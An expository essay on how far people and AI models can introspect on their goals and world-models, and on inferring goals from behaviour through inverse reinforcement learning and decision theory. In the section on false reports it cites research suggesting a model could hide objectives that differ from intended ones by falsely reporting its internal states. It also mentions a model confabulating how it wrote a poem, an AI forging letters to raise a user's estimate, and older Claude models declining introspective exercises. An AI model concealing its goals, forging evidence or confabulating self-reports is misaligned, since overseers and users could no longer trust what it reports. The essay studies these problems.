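# How far people and AI systems can introspect on their goals and world-models

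## What it means to have access to one's own goals and world-model

Introspection is how a person learns about their own present thoughts, feelings, beliefs and wants without having to observe themselves from outside. Philosophers since Locke and Kant have argued over how it works, and psychologists have tested how far to trust it. In the past few years, researchers have begun to ask the same questions about large language models such as Claude and Gemini, which produce fluent statements about their own aims and reasoning when asked. No simple definition of introspection is widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), and part of the disagreement over whether people or machines have it is about what the word means.

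The question matters most when someone else has to act on the answer. Anyone trying to help a person needs to know what that person wants and what they believe about the world, and a company that deploys an AI system needs to know the same about the system. Self-report (anything an agent says about its own goals, beliefs, reasons or internal states) is usually the easiest evidence to get, but its value depends on what the agent can find out about itself.

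### A simplified agent

The problem takes a sharp form in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. There John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, replaced the human being with a textbook agent simple enough to write down. The agent has a world-model, which it uses to infer what is the case and to predict what its actions will bring about. In Wentworth's version this is a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent also has a utility function, a formal stand-in for its goals, which assigns a number to each way the world could be. It then picks the action A that maximises

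E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here X stands for all the variables in the world-model, and u is the utility function. The notation do(A) means that the agent works out what follows from making A happen, rather than from learning that A has happened. For example, umbrella sales predict rain, but selling umbrellas does not cause it. E is the expectation, which averages utility over all the states of the world that the model allows, weighted by how probable each state is once the agent has done A.

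Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning that the agent infers them rather than observing them directly. A person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches their eyes and the vibrations that reach their ears. More careful reasoning cannot always determine the value of a latent variable, since even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Some latent variables may be little more than convenient summaries. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Abram Demski, 2021) gives depression as an example. People talk about it as one hidden condition that explains a range of symptoms, but many psychologists believe that there are only the symptoms, which strongly reinforce one another.

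Suppose a woman sends parcels to a cousin abroad whom she will never meet. She cares about the cousin's wellbeing, which is a latent variable in her world-model, but she sees only letters. Her utility is 10 if the cousin is well and 0 if not, minus 1 for the trouble of sending parcels. She thinks the chance that the cousin is well is 0.8 with parcels and 0.6 without. Sending them therefore has an expected utility of 8 − 1 = 7 and not sending them has 6, so she sends them. But 7 is only her estimate, and her actual utility is 9 if the cousin is well and −1 if not. She may never learn which it is.

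Wentworth insists on this difference between an agent's estimate of its utility and the utility itself. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy. If a neighbour has been stealing the parcels and writing the grateful letters himself, the woman's estimate stays high while what she cares about goes badly. An AI system that aimed to raise her estimate could do so by forging better letters. Wentworth's own example is an AI system that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person misses a genocide that the pictures do not show, or ranks a world low because a news broadcast in it shows mass graves, and the system infers that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

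People may never learn whether they got what they wanted. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth imagines a customer who pays to have their name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If someone removed the plaque at the last minute, the customer might never find out. Wentworth also doubts that a "true" utility always exists. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what in the world could satisfy or frustrate that value.

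The agent never computes many of the model's variables, which bears directly on introspection. An agent's world-model has to fit inside the agent, yet cover a larger world that includes the agent. Wentworth's solution comes from programming, where a program can store a rule that generates an endless list and compute only the entries that something else requires. Utility can be handled the same way. If total utility is the sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) and so on, and a choice affects only X₃, the agent can compare its options on f(X₃) alone. The woman may therefore care about everyone in her cousin's village without ever having thought about any of them.

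### Who can see what

Wentworth claims that neither the designers of an AI system nor the system itself can look directly into the agent's world-model. They can see the agent's behaviour and possibly the low-level system that implements the agent, which is neurons in a person, and weights (the numbers fixed in training) and activations (the numbers computed at each layer while processing an input) in a neural network. He says the agent may have "some introspective access, but not full or perfectly reliable introspection". He does not argue for these claims, and his formal argument about latent variables does not require him to. Applied to people or language models, however, they are empirical claims, and "some" could mean anything from almost no access to almost complete access.

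In the parcel case, a neighbour can count the parcels, a neuroscientist could scan the woman's brain, and either could ask her why she sends them. The parcels alone fit several goals, since she might want her cousin to be well, or want the letters, or want to be the kind of person who sends parcels. Demski calls this sort of problem non-identifiability, meaning that many hypotheses remain consistent with the data even when the data are unlimited. The woman's answer would help if she can tell which goal she is acting on.

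Perfect introspection would give the woman her utility function and her world-model, including the 0.8, but she would not learn how the cousin is, because the cousin's actual state lies outside her head. A person can therefore know exactly what they want without knowing whether they are getting it. Conversely, someone can be visibly content with their life but unable to explain what appeals to them about it.

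Someone who could read an agent's entire world-model would still have to find what its latent variables correspond to, if anything, in another agent's model or in the world. This problem is Wentworth's main subject. For example, an AI system might track every symptom of depression and every link between them, but have no single variable for depression. It would still have to work out what people meant when they asked it to cure depression.

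### Four meanings of introspective access

When someone claims that an agent has introspective access to its goals, they may be claiming any of four things.

The least demanding sense of access is that the agent's reports are faithful, meaning that they match what drives its behaviour, however the match came about. Jack Lindsey (2026), in the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may accurately describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because its training included that description, without inspecting its own architecture. People can also describe themselves accurately without introspecting. If the woman says that she sends parcels because she cares about her cousin, she may be right, but she may be saying it only because anyone in her family would.

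A report is grounded if the state it describes produced it. Under Lindsey's counterfactual test, the description would have changed if the state had been different. Under the "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report.

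Privileged access instead requires the agent to have information about its own states that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. A person knows that they are hungry without consulting any evidence, while everyone else has to go by the person's face, words or physiological measurements. Philosophers have used the phrase for two ideas, both listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*. One is that self-knowledge is especially secure, and the other is that it comes by a method that works only in the first person. In *Introspection and Evidence*, Alex Byrne keeps "privileged" for the first and calls the second "peculiar" access, because a method can be exclusive to its owner without being reliable. Privileged access can be poor too, since it only has to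 be better than one's access to other people's states. A novice astronomer who confuses stars with planets is bad at knowing whether he is seeing a planet, but he is probably even worse at knowing whether the colleague beside him is seeing one, since her eyes might be shut.

A report can be grounded without giving privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini models to judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. Temperature is an externally fixed setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In one trial at a low setting, Gemini described its recent responses as consistent and focused and correctly concluded that the temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the verdict. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access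 Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anybody could draw the same conclusion from the same text. They compare it to taking a sleeper's temperature and handing over the thermometer when the sleeper wakes. If the sleeper then reports a fever, the report is correct and the fever caused it, but nobody would call it introspection. When they ran a version of the task on four other models, prompts for a "crazy" sentence nearly always led to a verdict of high temperature, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

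Song and colleagues require that introspection be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Under Aoki and colleagues' strict definition, the model can reliably recover the quantity in question because its internal states encode it, while an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot. A fact that an outsider could recover from the text only with a very large amount of computation might therefore count as privileged under Song and colleagues' definition but not under the stricter one.

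In the most demanding sense, access requires a dedicated process that represents the agent's own states as such. Lindsey describes a model that is asked what it is thinking about while an experimenter stimulates neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The report is accurate and was caused by the stimulated state, but before producing the final word, the model had no representation of itself as having a thought about love. Lindsey requires that this kind of "metacognitive representation" exist before or during the report, and he says his experiments provide only indirect evidence of it.

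Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, explain what introspection requires by analogy with programming. Every program uses the values it holds in memory, but a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A language model computes everything it does from its internal states, so using those states is not enough for introspection. A model that labels a film review as positive is reading out an internal state, and nobody calls this introspection. Accurate reports are not enough either. A one-line rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of their size passes a threshold could detect tampering reliably without representing anything about the system as a state of that system. Researchers disagree about whether any current model does better than this rule.

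Somebody who wants to learn an agent's goals strictly needs only a faithful report, but a faithful report that isn't grounded can easily become false. Suppose the woman's concern for her cousin fades and she keeps sending parcels out of habit. If family convention produced her explanation, she will keep giving it even though it is no longer true. Privileged access determines whether her report adds anything to what a patient observer could already have learned. A dedicated process matters less for this purpose than for claims about self-awareness, because a crude mechanism that reliably tracked her goals would serve an outsider just as well.

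According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers would apply the word "introspection" to anything but a person's current or very recent mental life, and many would add that it must detect a state that already existed. A goal that lasts for years fits this description poorly, as does a preference that the agent has never had occasion to compute. If asked whether she would rather the cousin were healthy and lonely or ill and among friends, the woman may have to work out an answer on the spot, and her reply then seems less like a reading of her utility function than a new use of it. Researchers who study language models differ on the same issue. *Me, Myself, and π*, a 2026 paper, treats introspection as reasoning over a model's own policy, meaning how the model would respond to given inputs. Lindsey prefers to call that self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for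 access to internal states. Evidence about an agent's goals will often be evidence of self-modelling in his sense.

### Why a report can be false

An agent may give a false self-report because it lacks access to the truth, but the false report alone does not show this. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it had written it. The account included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the rhythm. Gemini had no means of reading aloud, and the claim most likely came from the many human writers in its training data who describe their work that way. In people, a sincere but invented account of one's own reasons or states is called confabulation. As Von Eckhardt summarises their view in *Introspection, psychology of* (2017), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain what caused their responses by drawing on an implicit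 common-sense theory rather than by introspecting. Ericsson and Simon, however, worked out conditions under which such reports are reliable.

An agent may also have access that it cannot put into words. Lindsey notes that people who can neither speak nor write presumably still introspect, and that some animals may too. This can happen to anyone on a small scale. The woman might notice that a letter leaves her uneasy about her cousin but be unable to say what in it made her uneasy. If pressed for a reason, she may mistakenly name the handwriting, even though she is right that she is uneasy.

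People and AI systems can also have access to their goals but give misleading answers about them. The woman may know that she sends the parcels to get the thank-you letters but tell her family otherwise. Lindsey suggests that an AI model might recognise that its objectives differ from those its developers intended and learn to conceal this by reporting its internal states selectively or falsely. Training can also suppress answers without any intent to conceal. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's introspective exercises, and versions of the same models trained to avoid refusals did better, so testing only the ordinary versions would have underestimated what the models could report.

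The right response depends on the cause. If the agent has no access, repeating the question will not help and may just produce a more detailed invention. If the agent has trouble putting the answer into words, an easier format may help, such as a choice between two options or a rating. If the answer is misleading, one needs a check that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, and Lindsey suggests that interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, may increasingly have to build "lie detectors" for this. These cases are hard to tell apart. Even if the woman's choices or a model's activations carry the information that the report left out, the agent may not have knowingly withheld it, because the information may sit in a part of the system that passes nothing to the part that produces the words.

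## What behaviour shows about an agent's goals

To work out what someone wants from what they do, an observer needs a theory of how wants lead to actions. Economists traditionally assume that people choose the option they prefer among those they have. On this assumption, a shopper who could afford either tea or coffee and bought tea prefers tea. Paul Samuelson built an account of consumer behaviour on this idea, which economists call revealed preference. A purchase shows only which drink she prefers, but choices between gambles can show how much more she likes one than the other. Suppose she likes tea best and water least, and would be equally happy with a certain coffee or a gamble that gives her a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of water. Coffee then lies 70 per cent of the way from water to tea on her utility scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the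 1940s that sufficiently consistent choices between gambles fix a utility function, except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

Most goals take more than one choice to pursue, and each choice changes what the agent can do next. Machine learning researchers describe such a situation by its states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a, s′) replaces the utility function and assigns a number to each step. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the policy, which reverses the usual reinforcement learning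 problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function.

The inverse method has worked in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, and whose recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists have also inferred what Danish households want from cars, based on their behaviour when taxes on new cars were very high, and used the result to predict the effects of taxes that Denmark had never tried. In both cases the researchers had to assume a lot about what people believe and how well they choose.

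### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of rewards usually makes the observed policy optimal. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because an agent with nothing to gain does equally well whatever it does. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

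(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state and I is the identity matrix. P* holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and Pₐ holds the probabilities under action a. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy, so the condition means that the agent never gains by switching to a for one step. A reward of zero in every state satisfies the condition, and so does doubling any reward that satisfies it. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by favouring rewards that are small and that make the observed policy outperform the alternatives by a wide margin. This makes the problem solvable, but the reward that describes an agent's actual goals may have neither property.

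Later methods usually assume that the agent makes mistakes, and that it makes costly ones less often than cheap ones. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. An agent with zero reward would then act at random, so any consistent habit rules the zero reward out. Infinitely many others remain, including every reward of the form

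R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a sequence of steps, the added terms cancel because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this "potential-based shaping" never changes which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without more knowledge of the environment.

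For the woman from the previous section who sends parcels to her cousin, let γ be 0.9, and give a potential of 10 to the state in which a parcel is in the post and 0 to every other state. Posting a parcel now earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. One step later the parcel arrives or goes missing, and she loses 10, which is worth 9 at the time of posting, so the two cancel. Her behaviour therefore cannot show whether she values having a parcel on its way and counts the end of the wait as a loss, or cares about neither. This difference matters to somebody who wants to know what she cares about, but somebody who only wants to predict her or run errands for her can ignore it, because the same actions are best under both rewards.

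Recent work has extended this limit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for very general environments, including continuous ones, and adds that the reward is also unconstrained on events that never occur under the agent's policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains the limit. Choice probabilities depend only on the differences in value between the actions open to the agent in a given state, so raising all of those values equally does not change behaviour. Researchers can adopt a convention to select one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, but this gives them no further information about the agent.

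Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of several kinds would leave unknown about an agent's reward function. One of their results, that behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action, is important for anyone whose goals concern outcomes. The woman's expected utility was 7 if she sent parcels and 6 if she did not, because they made her cousin more likely to be well. A different woman who gets 7 from sending parcels and 6 from not sending them, whatever happens to her cousin, would behave identically.

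The two women behave differently when circumstances change. If a neighbour starts stealing the parcels and both women find out, sending them no longer improves the cousin's chances, but the trouble of sending still subtracts 1. For the woman who cares about her cousin, sending is now worth 5 and not sending is worth 6, so she stops, while the other woman carries on. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the consequences of an action change, a reward learned beforehand may assign any value to that action and still fit the original data. This result holds only if rewards can depend on how an action turns out, and not just on the state and the action. People who want others to be happy, and not merely to have tried to help them, have goals that depend on how their actions turn out.

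Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and others have found that watching an agent in several different environments reduces the ambiguity. In the parcel case, a single theft is enough. An agent's mistakes can also help. If someone always picks the better of two courses of action, her choices show which one she prefers but not by how much. If her mistakes follow the standard formula with β = 1, picking the better one 73 times in 100 means the two differ in total reward by about 1, and picking it 88 times in 100 means they differ by about 2. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between action sequences of any length, would determine the reward of every possible step. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact formula for the mistakes, which real people are unlikely to follow.

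Sometimes an observer doesn't need to find the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for any reward that would lead a player to respond to opponents in about the same way as the true reward would. Even finding such a reward can be impossible if the observer sees the players use only one fixed pair of strategies.

### Beliefs and utilities trade off

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the agent expects to happen. Suppose the observer doesn't know this, and sees only that the woman will pay at most 20 for a parcel that helps only if it arrives. If p is her probability that it will arrive and v is what its arrival is worth to her, then p × v = 20. This fits p = 0.2 and v = 100, where she doubts the post but values the parcel highly, and it also fits p = 0.5 and v = 40, where she is more hopeful but values it less. Watching her buy a hundred more parcels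 at the same price would not show which is right. Offering her guaranteed delivery would, if she believed the guarantee, because she would pay up to 100 in the first case and only 40 in the second.

In extreme cases, the same action can fit opposite goals if the agent's beliefs differ too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob. Bob can win only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Calling would be rational if Alice wanted the money and judged from the odds that she would win. It would also be rational if she wanted to seduce Bob by letting him win and judged from his confidence that he had the winning cards.

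Researchers usually infer either an agent's goals or its beliefs from its behaviour by making assumptions about the other. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the agent's reward, typically by assuming that the agent knows the real probabilities. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) instead infers people's beliefs from experiments in which they choose between two cages, A and B, by assuming that the value of a correct answer is known. The choices can identify these beliefs if the experiment includes prior odds very close to 0 or 1.

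Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives both probabilities and utilities from choices alone. In his theory, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. To find the woman's p, one can let her choose between winning a prize if the parcel arrives and winning the same prize if a wheel stops on red, and vary how much of the wheel is red. The value of the prize cancels out because it is the same in both bets. If she is indifferent when half of the wheel is red, her p is 0.5, and v must be 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. (Savage did not need a wheel with known odds, because he built the probability scale from preferences between bets.) *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) separates beliefs from utilities in a similar way for agents whose beliefs vary from one occasion to the next. Choices between options with the same outcome in every state fix the utilities, and choices between these options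 and uncertain ones then reveal how the agent's beliefs are distributed.

This method takes too many choices. Savage's theorem requires preferences over all possible assignments of outcomes to states, and Demski points out that many of these are nonsensical. One assigns the outcome "the cousin enjoys the parcel" to every state, including the one where the parcel is at the bottom of the sea. Nobody can offer the woman that option. One could describe it and ask whether she would take it, but her answer would be a self-report, only as reliable as her ability to predict her own preferences.

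Even a complete set of answers does not determine the woman's probabilities, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990. The bet on the wheel reveals p only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the parcel arrives. Suppose money is worth four times as much to her if it arrives, because the post is then working and she can buy more parcels. Then indifference at half a wheel means that p is 0.2, not 0.5, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Economists call such a utility function state-dependent. An option's expected utility is the sum over all states of p(s) × u(s, outcome), which stays the same if we multiply a state's probability by any positive number and divide every utility in that state by the same number. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then leaves the agent's ranking of options unchanged. Savage's axioms require the woman to rank prizes in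 the same order in every state, but not to value a prize equally in each. The economist Edi Karni has argued that the usual way of inferring probabilities from choices therefore rests on a convention that the choices cannot justify.

Even when an agent's beliefs and utilities can be separated in theory, data on its choices may not be enough to separate them in practice. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents with known beliefs and utilities and tried to recover them from choices. He could estimate quite precisely how reliably an agent chose the option with the higher expected utility, but the same data barely narrowed down its beliefs and utilities. Adding gambles with stated odds makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but with the same number of choices it shrank the range of uncertainty about them by less than 1 per cent. Better-designed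 gambles might shrink it further, which Helzner leaves to future work.

Behaviour can sometimes disprove a claim about beliefs even when nobody knows the agent's utilities. Suppose the woman says every month that her parcel has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, but the months when she packs expensive gifts are the months when parcels get through. If the contents have no effect on delivery and her goals stay the same, she must be acting on information that her stated 50 per cent leaves out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which develops this test for language models, proves the general version. If an agent acts on its stated belief, an observer who knows that belief can learn nothing more about the truth from the agent's action. If the observer can learn more, no utility function can reconcile the stated belief with the behaviour. Passing the test does not prove that the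 report is true.

### Separating goals from mistakes

People make systematic errors as well as random ones. They are overconfident, they underestimate how long projects will take, and they let irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide an agent into a reward and a planner. The planner is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, or policy, including the agent's biases. The observer has to infer both the reward and the planner from the policy alone.

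Three absurd pairs of planner and reward fit any person's behaviour perfectly. In the rational pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person then values everything they do for its own sake and has never made a mistake. The anti-rational pair reverses both signs, so the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst action. In the empty pair, the reward is zero and the planner ignores it, so the person wants nothing and behaves as they do anyway. More observation cannot rule out any of these pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

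When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, each of the three absurd pairs takes only a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible description of the woman needs more code. It would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies, and people who watched the same behaviour would disagree about that. The long failure to find any simple procedure for separating goals from mistakes supports the conjecture.

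Even if the conjecture were false, Occam's razor would still not be enough to identify an agent's goals. The sensible description is that the woman wants her cousin to be well and plans reasonably competently. Reversing both signs gives a woman who wants her cousin to suffer and plans so badly that she keeps helping. The reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether she loves or hates her cousin. Someone could invent a programming language in which the right answer is very short, but they would have to know the right answer first. Measures of simplicity that also count running time have the same problem.

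Choosing the wrong pair could do severe damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. This is a worst case, and nobody seriously believes that the woman hates her cousin. But an observer who rules this out is using knowledge about people that did not come from her behaviour.

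### People whom one's choices never affect

Wentworth points out that even an observer who knew that an agent was perfectly rational might not be able to infer all of its goals from its choices. Someone may care about people whose lives they cannot influence, and this will not affect what they choose. Suppose that the woman also cares about a stranger in Mumbai, whose happiness adds k to her utility, and that the stranger has a 0.7 chance of being happy whatever she does. Sending parcels is then worth 7 + 0.7k and not sending them is worth 6 + 0.7k. The difference is 1 for any k, positive or negative.

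This makes no practical difference while the woman has no way to affect the stranger. It matters once she gets help from a person or system more powerful than she is. An AI system acting for her might well affect people in Mumbai, and it could not learn from her past behaviour whether she minded. The same problem would arise if she inherited a fortune and could affect them herself.

De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an observer can fill such gaps by inferring values from other values, because people's values have a rational structure in which some explain others. If the woman sends medicine to her cousin because she thinks illness is bad for people, she presumably thinks it is bad for the stranger too. People usually reason about one another this way, and it often gives the right answer. But the observer has to correctly explain the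 values that show up in behaviour. The woman's parcels would look the same if she sent medicine because the cousin is family, and in that case the inference to the stranger would fail.

### How far assumptions narrow the field

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people routinely infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Since their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building them into AI systems. A comment on Demski's post plausibly suggests that some of these assumptions arise because people understand others partly by reusing their model of themselves. Someone who knows that she values happiness would find it strange to suppose that everyone else values misery and is bad at pursuing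 it.

That would explain why nobody takes the anti-rational pair seriously, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because observers who share an assumption will agree even when it is wrong. Observers also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and other work in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions. Shared assumptions are probably enough for observers to tell love from hatred, but are less likely to be enough for them to tell whether the woman sends parcels for her cousin's sake or out of a sense of duty.

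Another approach is to model people's systematic mistakes and estimate their biases and goals together. Suppose a man throws away his cigarettes every night and buys more every morning. If we allow only for random mistakes, we have to infer that he likes both buying cigarettes and throwing them away. If we allow for people giving too much weight to the present, we can infer that he wants to stop smoking and keeps failing. Owain Evans and colleagues have built models of this kind, which infer short-sighted planning and inconsistent discounting along with a person's preferences. The second explanation of the smoker is more believable, but it depends on an assumption about which kind of mistake he makes. If that assumption is wrong, more data will raise the probability the model assigns to the wrong goal.

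These assumptions are safest when the goal is narrow and familiar. Drivers want to get somewhere, they know the roads fairly well, and the recommended routes run through the same kind of traffic as the trips used to train the model. An observer has less reason to assume that an AI system resembles them. But researchers can easily give a language model thousands of choices that no person would ever face, which would resolve much of the ambiguity that comes from seeing an agent in only one environment. This would not separate the system's goals from its mistakes, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who has seen everything the agent would do.

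The poker example suggests looking at an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. This works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" represent those things, and a brain has no such labels.

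## What behaviour shows about an agent's world-model

An observer who does not know what an agent wants will struggle to work out what it believes, since a hopeful agent and a doubtful one with different goals may pay the same price for the same parcel. The problem is easier if the observer can set the agent's goal, as users can with many AI systems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, it must have learned how its environment behaves. The paper also shows how to extract this knowledge from the agent's goals and choices alone. This reverses inverse reinforcement learning, which needs a world-model to infer the goal behind a policy.

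Researchers still use "world model" loosely, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and in some senses of the term, any policy implicitly contains one. Richens and colleagues define it as an estimate, with a known limit on its error, of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

### The theorem

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in. It chooses its actions without randomness, based on its goal and what has happened so far.

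The simplest goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. An experimenter can chain several of these as sub-goals in a sequence, and can let the agent complete any one of several sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to judge which option is more likely to work. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

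The agent may make mistakes. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained, and do not require its preferences to obey axioms like Savage's. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

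|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The limit on the error shrinks as n grows, for any failure rate below 1. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it achieves a fixed share of what is possible on very long goals. When n is large and δ is small, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

### Reading a probability off a choice

Suppose an AI system posts parcels for the woman. It hands over a parcel at the counter, learns from a tracking service whether the parcel arrived, and returns with the next one. To find the probability of arrival that the system's behaviour encodes, an experimenter gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a blue button and then have at most k of the next ten parcels arrive, or press a red button and then have more than k arrive. The system can't affect the post, so it does best by choosing the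 likelier option, and the button it presses shows which one it chose. The button counts as one sub-goal and each parcel as two (posting it and the outcome), so the goal has a depth of 21.

The experimenter repeats the offer with higher and higher values of k. If each parcel has a 0.3 chance of arriving, the two halves have these chances of success:

| k | At most k arrive | More than k arrive | Better choice |
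|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | blue |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | blue |

The system switches from red to blue at k = 3, so the estimate is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Richens and colleagues also give a pseudocode version of the procedure, which first subtracts a half from the switching point and so gives 0.25. The two versions converge as the number of trials grows. The experimenter doesn't need to post ten parcels, because the first button press at each k is enough. The experimenter can then repeat the procedure for every other state, action and outcome to recover the whole model.

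Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since a perfect agent would switch at three for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. The theorem's general guarantee is looser, putting the estimate within 0.145 of the true value, and narrowing that to 0.05 would take goals of depth 169. But the procedure tolerates large shortfalls in the agent's performance. An agent that always achieved at least two thirds of the best possible success rate would still have to switch at exactly three. One that achieved only half could switch at two, three or four.

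How much the system values a parcel's arrival doesn't affect the calculation, because the experimenter has fixed what counts as success and both halves of the offer lead to it, much as both bets paid the same prize in Savage's method. This avoids the trade-off between beliefs and utilities, but only if the agent really adopts the goal, and the woman might instead press whichever button she liked.

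Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure, which sets a run of successes against a run of failures, in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The agents planned with an explicit learned model that the procedure could not access, so the experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from behaviour when the agent has one. It did not test whether agents built without a model acquire one, and the only support for that claim is the proof.

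### What the theorem leaves open

The procedure recovers the real probabilities because the theorem defines the agent's competence by its real success. Recovering the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true, requires assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world-model. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. However, this assumes that the agent has a world-model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

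Richens and colleagues also claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Conversely, an agent that plans too badly to act on its knowledge may know much more than the procedure recovers.

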